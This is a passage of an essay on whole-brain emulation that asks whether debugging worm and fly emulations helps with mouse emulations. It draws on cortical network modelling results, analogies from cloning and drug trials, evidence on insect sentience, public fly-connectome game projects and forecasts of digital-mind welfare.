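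The size of a neuron also affects plasticity, the way connections change with activity. Many neurons prevent runaway activity by strengthening or weakening all their synapses together, which is called synaptic scaling. To do this, a neuron has to sense its overall activity and transport receptors to or from its synapses. In another abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, Bellotti, Aljaberi, Forni and O'Leary report that this takes longer in larger neurons, so the correction can arrive after the need for it has passed. In their model, synaptic scaling can then cause instability unless the neuron responds more slowly or scales its synapses less accurately. If modellers tuned synaptic scaling in small fly neurons and copied it into large mouse neurons, it could make the mouse emulation unstable.

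Mice learn more than flies do, and their wiring varies between individuals partly because of their experiences. So a static model might pass many tests in a fly but fail sooner in a mouse.

The clearest lesson from practice on worms is that emulations should include chemical signalling, but most of the detailed repairs will have to be made again for mammals. The 461 known pairings of a neuropeptide with a receptor are for worms. Zanichelli and colleagues cite estimates of 500–850 different peptides in the mouse brain, roughly half of them classical neuropeptides. Software that represents a chemical drifting between cells could be reused, but it would need a new list of which cells release the chemical and which respond to it.

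Researchers who model mammal brains can also study these chemicals directly in mammals. *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits* describes a model of a mouse brain region. The model has over 10,000 neurons, 30 million synapses and inputs that release noradrenaline, a chemical involved in alertness. It predicted how firing in the living region changes when researchers block noradrenaline's receptors. Flies use a related chemical, octopamine, instead of noradrenaline, so fly models offer only approximate practice for modelling noradrenaline in mammals.

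Larval zebrafish would be better practice for mammals in several of these respects. They are vertebrates that make noradrenaline and use glutamate as their main excitatory transmitter, and Zanichelli and colleagues list the fly's evolutionary distance from mammals as a disadvantage compared with fish. But many people would expect a faulty run of a fish emulation to do more harm than a faulty run of a fly emulation, so getting more fixes that carry over might mean more harm per run.

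### What is lost when a network shrinks

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and each cortical neuron receives thousands of inputs. If small networks behaved like large ones, this difference would matter little, and researchers could debug a miniature mouse cortex before running a full one. *Scalability of asynchronous networks is limited by one-to-one mapping* (van Albada, Helias and Diesmann, 2014) shows how far a network can shrink before its behaviour changes.

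Consider a neuron with $K$ inputs from its own network, each of strength $J$ and with average activity $\nu$. It also receives input from outside, with mean $\mu_{\text{ext}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{ext}}$. Roughly,

$$\text{mean input} = JK\nu + \mu_{\text{ext}}, \qquad \text{variance of input} = J^2K\nu + \sigma^2_{\text{ext}}$$

The variance measures how much the input fluctuates, and it matters because cortical neurons often fire when a fluctuation pushes them over their threshold.

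Suppose a modeller halves the number of inputs to save memory, and doubles their strength to compensate. The mean is unchanged, since $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. But the variance from inside the network doubles, since $2^2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2$. The modeller can cancel the increase by making the outside input steadier, until it doesn't fluctuate at all. After that nothing is left to reduce. The smallest share of the inputs that the modeller can keep is

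$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{int}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{int}} + \sigma^2_{\text{ext}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{int}}$ is the variance from inside the full-sized network. If 90% of the variance comes from inside, the modeller can remove only a tenth of the inputs. This is about the limit that van Albada and colleagues found in a detailed model of a small piece of cortex. In a simpler artificial network, the limit was 73%.

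A modeller who shrinks a network below the limit can still get the average firing rates right, but how strongly and for how long the activity of pairs of neurons rises and falls together will change. These correlations affect how synapses change during learning and how much information a group of neurons can carry. A shrunken model might therefore have the right firing rates and still learn the wrong things.

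Strengthening the remaining synapses by a smaller amount keeps the variance constant but changes the feedback in the network. Van Albada and colleagues showed this problem by enlarging a network of inhibitory neurons from 10,000 to 50,000, giving each neuron five times as many inputs. Dividing the strength of each synapse by $\sqrt{5}$, a common choice, increased the total feedback by a factor of about 2.2 and caused large oscillations. When they divided it by 5 instead, the correlations kept their shape.

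Van Albada and colleagues' result implies that researchers can enlarge a network if they use the right rule and keep the same design. A mouse brain has a different design from a fly brain, so their result doesn't show how to convert fly settings into mouse settings. It also doesn't cast doubt on rules about single neurons, because they assumed that the neurons were already correct.

The result is a stronger objection to debugging pieces of a mouse brain separately. Van Albada and colleagues point out that any model that replaces some of the brain's own connections with outside input is in effect a shrunken model. They estimate that the smallest piece of cortex that can include most of its neurons' synapses has about 100,000 neurons, since each neuron has about 10,000 inputs and connects to roughly a tenth of its neighbours.

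### Runaway activity in a model of macaque cortex

The most informative mammalian failure happened when researchers joined such pieces together. A group at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany had a model of a square millimetre of cortex with realistic activity. They adapted it to 32 vision-related areas of the macaque cortex and connected them using data from hundreds of tracing studies. According to *Building a model of the brain* (2021), each area has between 73,251 and 197,936 neurons.

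When Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues ran the network (*Fundamental activity constraints lead to specific interpretations of the connectome*, 2015), most areas had realistic activity in their upper layers, but the excitatory neurons in layers 5 and 6, the deepest layers of the cortex, were almost silent. The researchers tried to make these neurons fire by increasing the outside input, but an increase of a few per cent sent the network into a state with impossibly high firing rates. In a mathematical approximation of the network, this transition occurred at an increase of only 0.77%.

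As in the earlier gain example, feedback loops caused the problem, but here they ran through many groups of neurons, and nobody could tell by looking which loops were responsible. Schuecker and colleagues used the approximation to find the unstable balance point between normal and runaway activity, then calculated the smallest wiring change that would move it back to a safe distance. The worst loop connected area 46 and the frontal eye field, two areas towards the front of the brain.

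Four rounds of correction to a model of macaque visual cortex changed the neurons' total inputs by an average of 11.3% and removed 35 of 603 connections between areas. Excitatory neurons in layer 5 then fired 3.0 times a second instead of 0.09, and those in layer 6 fired 0.4 times a second instead of almost never. *Full-density multi-scale account of structure and dynamics of macaque visual cortex* (2015) reports that the refined model's activity is stable and irregular, and that its areas influence one another in a pattern that agrees well with brain scans.

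The corrections were mostly within the uncertainty of the data. Connection probabilities inside each area changed by 9% on average, while results from separate experiments had differed by about 30%. The data on layer 5 were especially sparse, with only two reconstructed excitatory cells. Of the removed connections, 83% relied on a single tracer injection, compared with 59% of all connections.

A stable model can still be wrong. Schuecker and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the cortex outside their model might keep area 46 and the frontal eye field stable in a living macaque. If so, the original wiring was right, and correcting it hid the real fault, which was that the model left those parts out.

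Researchers could have developed the method for finding dangerous loops on a fly model, because the method works on any network whose neurons have a known relation between input and output. But the repair was a list of macaque connections to weaken, which couldn't have come from work on flies. The fly model wouldn't have given much warning of the problem either, since its neurons are silent without input and its feeding circuit tolerates synapses that are 30% too strong.

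### Matching firing rates in a mouse model

The Allen Institute's 2020 model of the mouse's primary visual cortex (Billeh et al.) has 230,924 neurons. About 52,000 neurons in the centre have realistic branches, and the simpler neurons around them prevent artefacts at the edge. The modellers based the connections on experimental data and then tuned them one layer at a time until the neurons fired at about the same rates as in living mice. Like real visual neurons, the model's neurons also responded most strongly to edges at particular angles.

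Rimehaug, Stasik and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations*, gave the model a new test. They compared its response to a flash of light with recordings from 44 mice, and looked at where electric current flows into and out of cells at each depth, as well as at firing rates. To score the current, they measured how far its pattern was from the typical mouse pattern, on a scale where the most unusual mouse scores 1:

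| Version of the model | Firing rates | Distance from typical current pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Too high in every group of neurons | 1.84 |
| Synapses retuned | Within the range of living mice | 1.26 |
| Feedback from another visual area added | Within the range of living mice | 0.41 |

Retuning the model was laborious. Rimehaug and colleagues first weakened the excitatory synapses onto one group of inhibitory neurons by 30%, because those neurons fired too fast. This reduced the inhibition on all the other neurons, which then fired faster. The team then had to multiply the strengths of various connections inside the model by factors between 0.2 and 2.5 to make all the firing rates acceptable. Even then, the model's pattern of electrical current was more unusual than any mouse's.

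The main remaining fault was that the model lacked the signals that other visual areas send back to the primary visual cortex in a living mouse. Rimehaug and colleagues added signals recorded from one of those areas, adjusted some synaptic strengths again, and moved some synapses in layer 6 closer to the cell body. With these changes, the model matched both kinds of measurement.

If they had checked only firing rates, they would have stopped at the second version and concluded that the model just needed calibration. *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* warns more generally that a model is under-constrained if it has to explain only a few phenomena at a time. The third version also has limits. It matches the average response to a flash, and its feedback is a replay of recordings, so the feedback can't respond to anything the visual cortex does.

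The lesson about testing, which is to measure several things at once, carries over between animals. Researchers could have learned it first from either flies or mice. The new synaptic strengths, however, apply only to one model of one part of the mouse nervous system.

### Correct measurements, wrong state

Parameter values don't always carry over even from a slice of an animal's brain to the living brain. In 2015 the Blue Brain Project, a large Swiss programme, published a simulation of a piece of a young rat's cortex with about 31,000 neurons. The project based much of the model on experiments on slices of rat brain kept alive in a dish.

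The fluid in such a dish usually contains more calcium than the fluid around neurons in a living brain, and calcium makes synapses release more transmitter. When the Blue Brain modellers simulated the calcium level of a typical dish, neurons across the whole circuit fired together in bursts. When they lowered it towards the level in a living animal, the circuit switched sharply to independent firing. The modellers presented this as a discovery about how cortex can switch states, and it may be one. It also means that an emulation with every synapse copied accurately from the dish would be stuck firing in synchronised bursts.

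A later Blue Brain model has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its makers filled gaps in the rat data with values from mice, adult animals and other parts of the cortex. The makers had no connectome, so they placed simulated neurons in a virtual volume, connected those whose branches came close together, and removed connections until the density looked right. The model's spontaneous activity resembles a living animal's but, as with the worm and fly models, this doesn't show that the settings are correct.

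Mice are much more similar to rats than to flies. If modellers can't yet tell whether it is safe to fill gaps in a rat model with mouse data, they have little reason to trust insect values in a mammal model.

### The newest mouse simulations

In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. The simulation has about 9 million neurons with realistic branches and 26 billion synapses, across 86 regions. It takes about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Most earlier models with this much detail covered only a small piece of cortex.

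The Fugaku run showed that computing power is no longer a barrier to running a detailed mouse cortex, but it didn't make the model's settings any more certain. Without a complete mouse connectome, the modellers had to estimate most of the connections from partial data. The simulation has about 2,900 synapses per neuron, while the mapped cubic millimetre of visual cortex has about 4,400. If each simulated synapse stands for one real synapse, the simulated neurons have about two-thirds of the inputs they should, which is below the limits van Albada and colleagues found in their two networks.

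Another recent approach does not use wiring data. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an artificial neural network that Wang and colleagues trained in 2025 on 900 minutes of recordings from the mouse visual cortex. The central part of the network is common to eight mice. To model a new mouse, the researchers keep that part fixed and retrain only the parts that handle the animal's eye movements, its behaviour and the mapping to its individual neurons. The resulting network predicts the activity of the new mouse's neurons better than one trained on that mouse alone. This is good evidence of carry-over between mice, but the network is a simulation and was not designed to transfer between species.

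These projects also affect when lessons from flies would arrive. The Allen Institute's article estimates that complete fly and zebrafish emulations will take three to eight years. Researchers are already running large models of mouse cortex and finding many of the faults in mice.

### Cloning and a drug trial

Cloning is a useful comparison because biologists also moved from simple animals to complex ones. In 1962 John Gurdon reported putting nuclei from tadpole intestines into 726 frog eggs, 10 of which (1.4%) became tadpoles able to feed. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only lamb from 277 eggs (0.4%), or from 29 embryos placed in ewes (3.4%). In 2018 Chinese researchers reported two healthy monkeys from 79 embryos made with fetal cells and placed in surrogates (2.5%). Embryos made with adult cells produced two more monkeys, which soon died. Decades of practice didn't make the first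 attempts in a new animal reliable. Some of the trouble was specific to primates. An earlier team had found that removing the chromosomes from a monkey egg, a standard step in other animals, also removed proteins the egg needed to divide. But the basic method carried over from frogs, and the monkey team used a chemical treatment that other researchers had developed largely in mice. The success rates can't show how much practice helped, because nobody knows how many monkey embryos would have failed without it. The rates also measure different outcomes, since a feeding tadpole is at a much earlier stage than a healthy monkey.

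The 2006 trial of TGN1412, an antibody designed to stimulate the immune system, shows how tests on a practice animal can falsely reassure researchers. Macaques had tolerated large doses. Doctors in London then gave six healthy men a dose 500 times smaller, relative to body weight, and within hours all six were critically ill from a massive immune reaction. They survived, some with lasting injuries. Researchers later found a likely reason: the antibody acts on a receptor called CD28, which one type of human immune cell carries and the same type of macaque cell lacks. More tests on macaques would not have exposed the danger, although a different test on human cells in a dish later did. Macaques are far closer to humans than flies are to mice, so an emulation team should expect some mouse faults to have no counterpart in flies. One trial can't show how common such faults are, and this one is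 famous because most first trials in humans go safely. It also tested whether a product was safe, whereas the practice stage is meant to find and repair errors. Faults that flies can't reveal would occur in mice whether or not the team had practiced on flies, though good results in flies might lead researchers to watch the mice less carefully.

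## What the practice stage may itself cost

The argument for practising on worms and flies depends on the assumption that emulating them causes very little suffering. Laboratories have long made a similar assumption about living worms and flies, which affects how they count the animals they use.

### Flies as replacements for mice

In 1959 the zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch published *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*. Most rules on animal research now follow their three principles:

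- **Replacement** means using something that can't feel, such as cells in a dish, instead of a conscious animal.
- **Reduction** means using fewer animals to get the same information.
- **Refinement** means causing less pain and distress to the animals that researchers still use, for example by giving them painkillers.

Britain's national centre for these principles, the NC3Rs, also recognises "partial replacement", which includes experiments on fruit flies and nematodes (the group of worms that includes *C. elegans*). It includes them because scientists do not currently consider these animals capable of suffering. Under this definition, a geneticist who studies a disease in flies instead of mice has replaced the mice, regardless of how many flies die.

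Practising on emulated flies before emulated mice is a software form of partial replacement. In the earlier invented example, 100,000 fly runs prevented 150 faulty mouse runs, or about 667 fly runs for each faulty mouse run prevented. If emulated flies feel nothing, the exchange is worthwhile at any ratio. But if a fly run does a thousandth of the harm of a faulty mouse run, the exchange does more harm than it prevents when the ratio exceeds 1,000 to one. Replacement then conflicts with reduction, so researchers have to keep track of how many fly runs they use.

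British and European Union laws on animal experiments currently protect only vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives), so nobody has to count the flies and worms used, and official statistics leave them out. The practice stage would involve more runs than later stages, with less oversight.

### Whether flies and worms feel anything

Almost every animal withdraws from damage, but withdrawal can be a pure reflex, so researchers look for other signs of pain. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues reviewed the evidence on insects against eight such signs, including brain regions that combine information from several senses, reactions that painkillers weaken, and a willingness to accept harm for a large enough reward. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six of the eight, which the reviewers considered strong evidence of pain. In a 2019 experiment, researchers amputated a leg from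 each fly in a group. After the wounds healed, the flies tried to escape temperatures that uninjured flies tolerated.

According to one theory, basic feeling in mammals depends on the midbrain, which combines signals about the body and its surroundings into a single representation of the animal in its environment. Some of the evidence comes from children born with little or no cortex, who still do things that normally involve consciousness. In 2016, the neuroscientist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued from anatomy that the insect brain does the same job. When a fly walks on a floating ball, for example, a structure called the central complex keeps track of which way the fly is facing.

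If they are right, the parts of a fly's brain that work like a mammal's would make the fly capable of feeling. This is awkward for practising on flies, because fixes to those same parts are the most likely to carry over to mammals.

Other evidence suggests that insects may not feel pain. Entomologists reported in 1984 that insects keep putting their full weight on a crushed foot, and that a locust kept feeding while a mantis ate it. The midbrain theory is also controversial. The neuroscientist Brian Key argues that feeling requires a cortex, which would rule out feeling in fish as well as flies.

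The case for feeling in worms is much weaker. Barron and Klein, who argue that insects feel, doubt that nematodes do. *C. elegans* does weigh harm against reward, since a hungry worm will cross a damaging chemical barrier to reach the smell of food when a well-fed worm would not. But Oressia Zalucki, Key and colleagues used earlier experiments to trace a similar trade-off, between food and a repellent chemical, to five neurons. Two detect the food and the repellent, two adjust the response, and one passes the command towards the muscles. Similar circuits control unconscious reflexes in mammals. This weakens the case for insects too, since trade-offs are one of the eight signs.

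A worm run probably does much less harm than a fly run, so averaging the harm over the whole practice stage would obscure the difference. Researchers could reduce the harm by finding as many faults as possible in worm emulations. But most worm neurons don't seem to fire spikes, so researchers would still need something more like a fly to learn how networks of spiking neurons crash.

### A small chance and many runs

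An emulated fly feels something only if living flies do and the copy preserves whatever makes them feel. Suppose there is a 20% chance that living flies feel, and a 5% chance that a model as crude as today's would feel if they do. The chance that the emulated fly feels is then 1%. (Both figures are invented.)

Most people would ignore a 1% chance that a fly model feels something if the model were run only a few dozen times, but fly runs now take very little computing power. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a hobbyist's account of simulating all 166,700 neurons in the male fly's nervous system, reports that one consumer graphics card runs the simulation at 1.46 times real speed. The card could complete 150,000 one-second runs, the break-even number in the earlier example, in about 29 hours.

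If one run of a fly model feels something, the others probably do too, so the risks in these runs are not independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the fly model can feel, in which case each run does 0.1 units of harm, and that a faulty mouse run does 1 unit. A million fly runs then have an expected harm of 1,000 units, but they do either no harm or 100,000 units, which is a hundred times the harm of the 1,000 faulty mouse runs in the original example. This doesn't matter to someone who cares only about expected harm, but someone who especially wants to avoid a disaster should allow fewer practice runs than the break-even formula does.

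One objection to this reasoning is that enough runs can make any non-zero chance look serious, even for video game characters, which almost nobody worries about. A possible reply is to act only on possibilities supported by some positive evidence. The 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, signed by scientists and philosophers, describes at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in insects but does not name nematodes. By that standard, living flies deserve some caution, and worms perhaps don't yet. Emulated flies are harder to judge, because all the evidence that they feel comes from living flies.

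Researchers could also apply Russell and Burch's other two principles, reduction and refinement, to emulations. Reduction is easier in software than in a laboratory, because a run with the same starting state, inputs and random numbers should give the same result. Researchers can therefore share a recording instead of repeating the run. In the blackjack game *FlyJack*, each of the fly's decisions already replays one of five stored simulations, so playing ten thousand hands adds no new runs. For refinement, researchers could stop a run as soon as it crashes and stimulate damage-sensing neurons only when a test requires it.

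### The living animals

Emulation also uses living animals. To map the male fly, researchers had to kill it and cut its nervous system into millions of thin sections, according to Gizmodo (2026). One fly is a small loss for a map that thousands of people can use, but an emulation needs more than a map. The worm atlas used recordings from 131 worms, and the flash test of the mouse visual cortex model used recordings from 44 mice.

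Zanichelli and colleagues propose a strategy that would kill more of the recorded animals, because it requires recordings and a brain map from the same individuals. Some of these animals would be larval zebrafish, which European law protects once they can feed independently, at about five days old.

Debugging would repeatedly need living animals, because finding out why a model made a wrong prediction often requires experiments on them, as it did with the fly's Usnea neuron. The harm to each living fly may also be more certain than the harm in each run of the emulation, because a living fly can suffer even if software can't.

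Sandberg made a related point about mammals in a talk that Gizmodo reported. Virtual laboratory animals can't replace real ones until they are accurate, and making them accurate will probably require experiments on real animals. Living animals are therefore harmed first, and any reduction in animal experiments comes later, or never if the mouse project fails halfway.

Of these animals, only the extra worms, flies and fish should count against the practice stage, minus any mice it saves. A mouse project would need mouse recordings even without practice on flies, and fly laboratories already breed and kill enormous numbers of flies for other research. Practice could save some mice if rules learned in flies reduced the need for mouse recordings, but nobody has shown how many.

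### What the public did with a fly

Google and the Janelia research campus released the male fly's connectome on 3 September 2026. Two days later Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a version connected to Minecraft, according to *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The software engineer Alex Wormuth had a version playing Doom on 6 September, and Jessica Paquette had one playing Super Mario 64 the next day. Paquette described her code as "100% vibe coded", meaning that an AI model wrote it from her instructions. By the end of the month there were hundreds of such projects.

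The documented project that came closest to hurting the fly was the Doom game. Gizmodo quotes Wormuth's explanation that when the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons called PPL101. In living flies, these neurons carry a punishment signal. If researchers activate them while a fly smells an odour, the fly later avoids that odour, as it would after an electric shock. The game is therefore built to punish the model, though learning to avoid something doesn't require feeling pain. (The "AI torture chamber" that caused a public row later that month used small language models instead of a fly, as Salvaggio (2026), in *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, explains.)

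The lack of respect in these projects bothers the designer and writer Matt Webb (2026), who wrote *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*. He thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient, so he doesn't imagine a fly trapped in software. But he sees sentience as a matter of degree, with flies closer to humans than rocks are, and thinks there is a small chance that future sentient software will descend from something like this connectome. He asks how people who treat a copy of a fly as a joke will treat a copy of a cat or a human baby. He calls the fly an easy trade-off and doesn't want the games to stop, but he wants people to begin practising respect and gratitude, even in very small ways.

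Mineault replied that nothing conscious was being harmed, but he doesn't offer a theory of consciousness to support this. His case is stronger if Barron and Klein are right about insects, because most of the demonstrations lack a sensory loop. On their view, feeling depends on combining information about a moving body and its surroundings, and a model with no working loop has little such information to combine.

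At least one hobbyist did close the loop, however. *Fly Rig Anatomy* describes a simulated fly that receives images from a webcam and drives a small walking machine, whose motion sensors feed back into the fly's senses of balance and leg position. This isn't good evidence that the model feels anything. The signals from its simulated eyes die out after the first stages, so a separate program has to detect motion in the image and stimulate neurons further in. But we can't be reassured about every public project on the grounds that it lacks a loop.

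The same page reports a crash mode in which any stimulus above about 7 millivolts sets off a loop in the regions for smell and memory. About 410 neurons then fire 400 times a second and never stop. The simulation takes its neuron settings from a model that Shiu and colleagues tested for one second at a time. The public runs therefore did some debugging, but they also show that people may leave a faulty model running for hours without noticing or caring. Nothing suggests that this pattern resembles pain.

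### After the debugging is done

A laboratory can stop practising once further runs would do more harm than they prevent, but it can't make everyone else who has a copy of its model stop. snedea's *FlyBrain* lets visitors to a web page feed a simulated fly or touch it and watch it startle. *A real fly brain* also runs in a browser, and DenisSergeevitch's *desktop-fly* keeps a simulated fly on the user's desktop. Unlike *FlyJack*, these programs simulate neurons live, so each new user adds runs.

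Releasing only the map would not have prevented this. Google and Janelia published the wiring, and hobbyists combined it with equations that were already public. TechSpot reports that Wormuth then made his code open source, so others could run or change the Doom fly. If a laboratory later finds and repairs a fault that causes pain in a model, it can't repair all the copies.

Most of September's runs shouldn't count against the practice stage, since Google and Janelia made the map to study how nervous systems work and would have released it anyway. Practice would add to the possible harm by producing better models. A debugged fly would be more fun to play with than one stuck in a loop, and it might also be more capable of feeling. The problem would be worse with a mouse. Practice might prevent 150 faulty runs in the laboratory, but the public could then run the finished emulation far more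 than 150 times, in games that punish it.

Open release lets outsiders check a model and find faults that its makers missed. A laboratory could keep some of this benefit by running tests that outsiders submit and returning the results without releasing the model. It would then have to pay for the computing, and outsiders would have to trust it to run the tests properly.

### Chomanski on institutions

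Chomanski argues that protecting emulations is mostly a matter of institutions. He starts from their vulnerability. An emulation depends on whoever controls its hardware for everything it needs, and that person can alter, copy or delete it.

He explores the question for animals with a thought experiment. Suppose all the stray kittens and puppies in a city will die before they can feel anything, and a genie offers to save them by placing them with willing families. Accepting would be fine if everyone could be trusted to act justly, but wrong if people enjoyed cruelty. The animals are equally vulnerable in both cases, so whether it is permissible to create them depends on how people are likely to treat them, which in the real world depends on whether institutions give people selfish reasons to behave well.

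The analogy suits finished emulations better than practice runs. The families in the story want healthy pets, whereas a team debugging a model expects many of its emulated animals to be faulty. Even a perfectly just researcher could therefore cause suffering by mistake.

Chomanski finds problems with relying on existing institutions to protect emulations. Ethics boards could review emulation research, but there are no agreed criteria for judging whether they protect anyone. Governments could extend the US Animal Welfare Act to emulations, but some legal scholars think officials enforce it too weakly, and one argues that the Act itself harms animals. Chomanski prefers to have agencies compete to protect humanlike emulations, which could earn money, pay an agency and switch to another if it did a bad job. This wouldn't work for emulated animals, because they can't sign contracts or complain.

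Instead, he suggests letting other people sue on behalf of abused emulated animals and keep part of the damages. The threat of a lawsuit would deter abuse, and a share of the damages would encourage people to look for abuse. He acknowledges that this would also give them a financial interest in abuse taking place. Liability insurers for emulation makers might counteract this by trying to prevent claims. He also worries that some countries might define abuse narrowly to attract research.

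Lawsuits seem more likely to work against a company than against members of the public. Chomanski argues that making humanlike emulations would probably take a lot of money and staff, and so be hard to hide. But while mapping the male fly took about a decade, running the result takes only a graphics card, and a plaintiff would have to find each owner and prove that something inside the machine had suffered. The company or institute that releases a mammal model is much easier to find. If it were liable for foreseeable abuse of the model by others, it would have a selfish reason to restrict access before release, since afterward it could no longer control how many times the model is run.

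## The view that mammalian and human stages dominate the harm

If practising on worms and flies goes well, it ends with a mouse emulation that works. People will then use it, perhaps for years and in far more copies than anyone ran while debugging it, and may later do the same with an emulated person. Someone who expects most of the suffering to come from that use might think it hardly matters which animal researchers debug first. This view combines three claims:

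1. Most harm will come from using working mammalian and human emulations, so debugging affects only a small share of it.
2. Practising on small animals changes when the harm happens, but not how much of it there is.
3. Success with flies makes mammalian emulation likelier or brings it forward, which adds to the harm.

This objection is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have combined these claims into a case against starting with flies. The people who come closest were arguing for something else. In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) fears that conscious software could suffer on an enormous scale, but he concludes that nobody should build it yet, not that debugging is unimportant. Zanichelli and colleagues expect success with small animals to attract funding for work on mammals, which they welcome.

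The claims about timing and funding also conflict. If practice only postpones mammalian emulation, it doesn't make it more likely or bring it forward. But a critic of practising on flies needs only one of these claims to be true.

### A small share of a large total

In the earlier invented example, 1,000 faulty mouse runs did 1,000 units of harm, and practising on flies prevented 150 units but did 100 units of harm to the flies. If everything people do with working mouse and human emulations adds another 10,000 units, the total without practice is 11,000. Practice prevents 150 of those units, or about 1.4%. Subtracting the harm to flies leaves a net reduction of 50 units, which is less than 0.5%.

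The closest thing to evidence about debugging's share of the harm is a survey. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts how much of the welfare of "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, would occur before deployment, for instance during training and safety testing. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%. In the example, debugging accounts for 9% of the harm, close to the median. If it accounted for 23%, practice would remove about 3.5% of the total instead of 1.4%.

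Most of the experts expected little or none of the welfare to come before deployment. One reason was that deployed copies would probably vastly outnumber the copies in training. Others suggested that training might be so intense, and life after it so uneventful, that most of the pleasure and pain would come during training. But Caviola and Saad told the experts to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system, which learns from data instead of copying a brain. They also asked about good and bad welfare together, so the answers are only a rough guide to how much of an emulated mouse's suffering would happen during debugging.

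Even if the share is as small as 1.4%, practice still prevents 150 units of harm. The share matters when the same effort could do more good in another way. Suppose rules about how people may treat working emulations would reduce the later harm by 2%. They would prevent 200 units without any fly runs, so anyone who had to choose should work on the rules. But neuroscientists would do most of the debugging and lawyers would write most of the rules, so one job needn't displace the other.

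A lot of later use also makes some fixes more valuable. If mouse researchers fail to notice that a pain circuit is twice as active as it should be, the fault will be present in every copy that people use. The next table shows what happens if practice changes the harm in later use as well as the harm in debugging:

| Effect of practice on harm in later use | Total harm with practice, including flies | Net saving |
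|---|---|---|
| 1% more | 11,050 | −50 |
| No effect | 10,950 | 50 |
| 1% less | 10,850 | 150 |
| 5% less | 10,450 | 550 |

Reducing later harm by 1% prevents 100 units of harm, as much as all the harm done to flies. The first row is there because better emulations might feel more, or more people might want to use them.

Whether a 1% reduction is realistic depends on why working emulations would suffer. Some of the later harm would come from faults nobody had found. If those faults caused a tenth of it, or 1,000 units, practice on worms and flies would need to prevent a tenth of that to reach 1%. Fixes for crude faults wouldn't contribute, because mouse researchers would find those faults anyway before releasing the emulation. Better tests might, such as comparing several kinds of measurement at once, because they can expose faults that normal behaviour hides.

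The rest of the later harm would come from what people do to emulations that work properly. If a laboratory gives an emulated mouse a painful disease to test a drug, a perfect copy will suffer as much as the mouse would, assuming it can feel, and debugging can't prevent that. So the claim that debugging affects only a small share of the later harm is most convincing if most of the suffering is deliberate, or at least foreseeable.

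### How many digital minds, and of what kind

The figure of 10,000 units is invented, and the real figure can't be forecast, but forecasts about digital minds in general suggest that later use could be very large. The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed in early 2025 gave a median probability of 73% that somebody will eventually create a digital mind, and 50% that it will happen by 2050. Their median estimate was that digital minds would collectively have the same capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one, and as a trillion humans within ten.

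One reason for such rapid growth is that whoever has enough computing power to train the first digital mind can probably run many copies of it immediately. Energy, public opposition or the law might slow this growth. The experts disagreed widely. Among those who thought digital minds would ever match a billion humans, the mean estimate was 89 years.

A large capacity for welfare could mean a great deal of happiness. The experts leaned slightly towards expecting the overall welfare of digital minds to be good ten years after the first one, though 20% expected it to be bad. The optimists pointed out that designers could build minds that enjoy their work, and that happier minds might be more productive. These reasons apply poorly to an emulated laboratory mouse, because its makers would be copying an animal that evolved to feel pain, and many of its users would want to study illness.

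Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, avoids the question of what software feels. He counts AI systems that have several observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. His main method is to estimate the demand for products that might have these traits, including virtual friends, assistants and robot pets, and add up the results:

| Year | Median number of digital minds | Mean |
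|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion |

The means are much higher because of a few unlikely scenarios with enormous numbers of artificial workers or simulated people. Shiller also projects how much computing power there will be, and concludes that it probably won't be the main limit and that what people want will matter more.

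Very little of this concerns brain emulations. The experts in the survey thought brain simulations were the kind of software most likely to be capable of experience, with a median probability of 88%, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems. But they gave brain simulations only a 15% chance of being the first digital minds, compared with 50% for machine learning. When they estimated how fast digital minds would multiply, they assumed the first one would be a machine-learning system. Caviola and Saad also told them to consider only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, which probably excludes emulated mice.

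Shiller mentions uploaded brains only as one possible form of "avatar", a digital stand-in that would usually represent someone who has died. His mean projection for 2050 includes about 340,000 avatars, or roughly 3 in every 100,000 digital minds.

The forecasts make it plausible that conscious software would spread quickly once it existed, but they are weak evidence that emulated mammals would. If they are accurate about which software will be common, emulated mice and people will account for a small share of all digital suffering. Anyone who dismisses fly debugging because it affects a small share would then also have to dismiss protecting emulated people. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds likely or important.

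### Harm postponed or harm avoided

Suppose practising on flies delays the first working mouse emulation by five years and has no other effect. Every faulty run and every later use then happens five years later. If suffering matters equally whenever it happens, the delay does not reduce the total harm.

If any fixes carry over, practice must do more than change when the harm happens. In the example, it prevents 150 faulty mouse runs. For later use, however, the claim about timing could be right, or the truth could be even worse, depending on what eventually stops the harm.

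Suppose the use of mouse emulations would cause 100 units of harm in 2040, and 20% more each year after that as computing gets cheaper. Use begins in either 2040 or 2045. If it begins in 2045, it starts at the level that computing power allows by then, about 249 units a year. The harm stops when effective protection arrives, which could be a law or a reliable way to prevent emulations from suffering:

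| When protection arrives | Total harm if use begins in 2040 | Total harm if use begins in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of 2050 in either case | 2,600 | 1,850 |
| Ten years after use begins | 2,600 | 6,460 |

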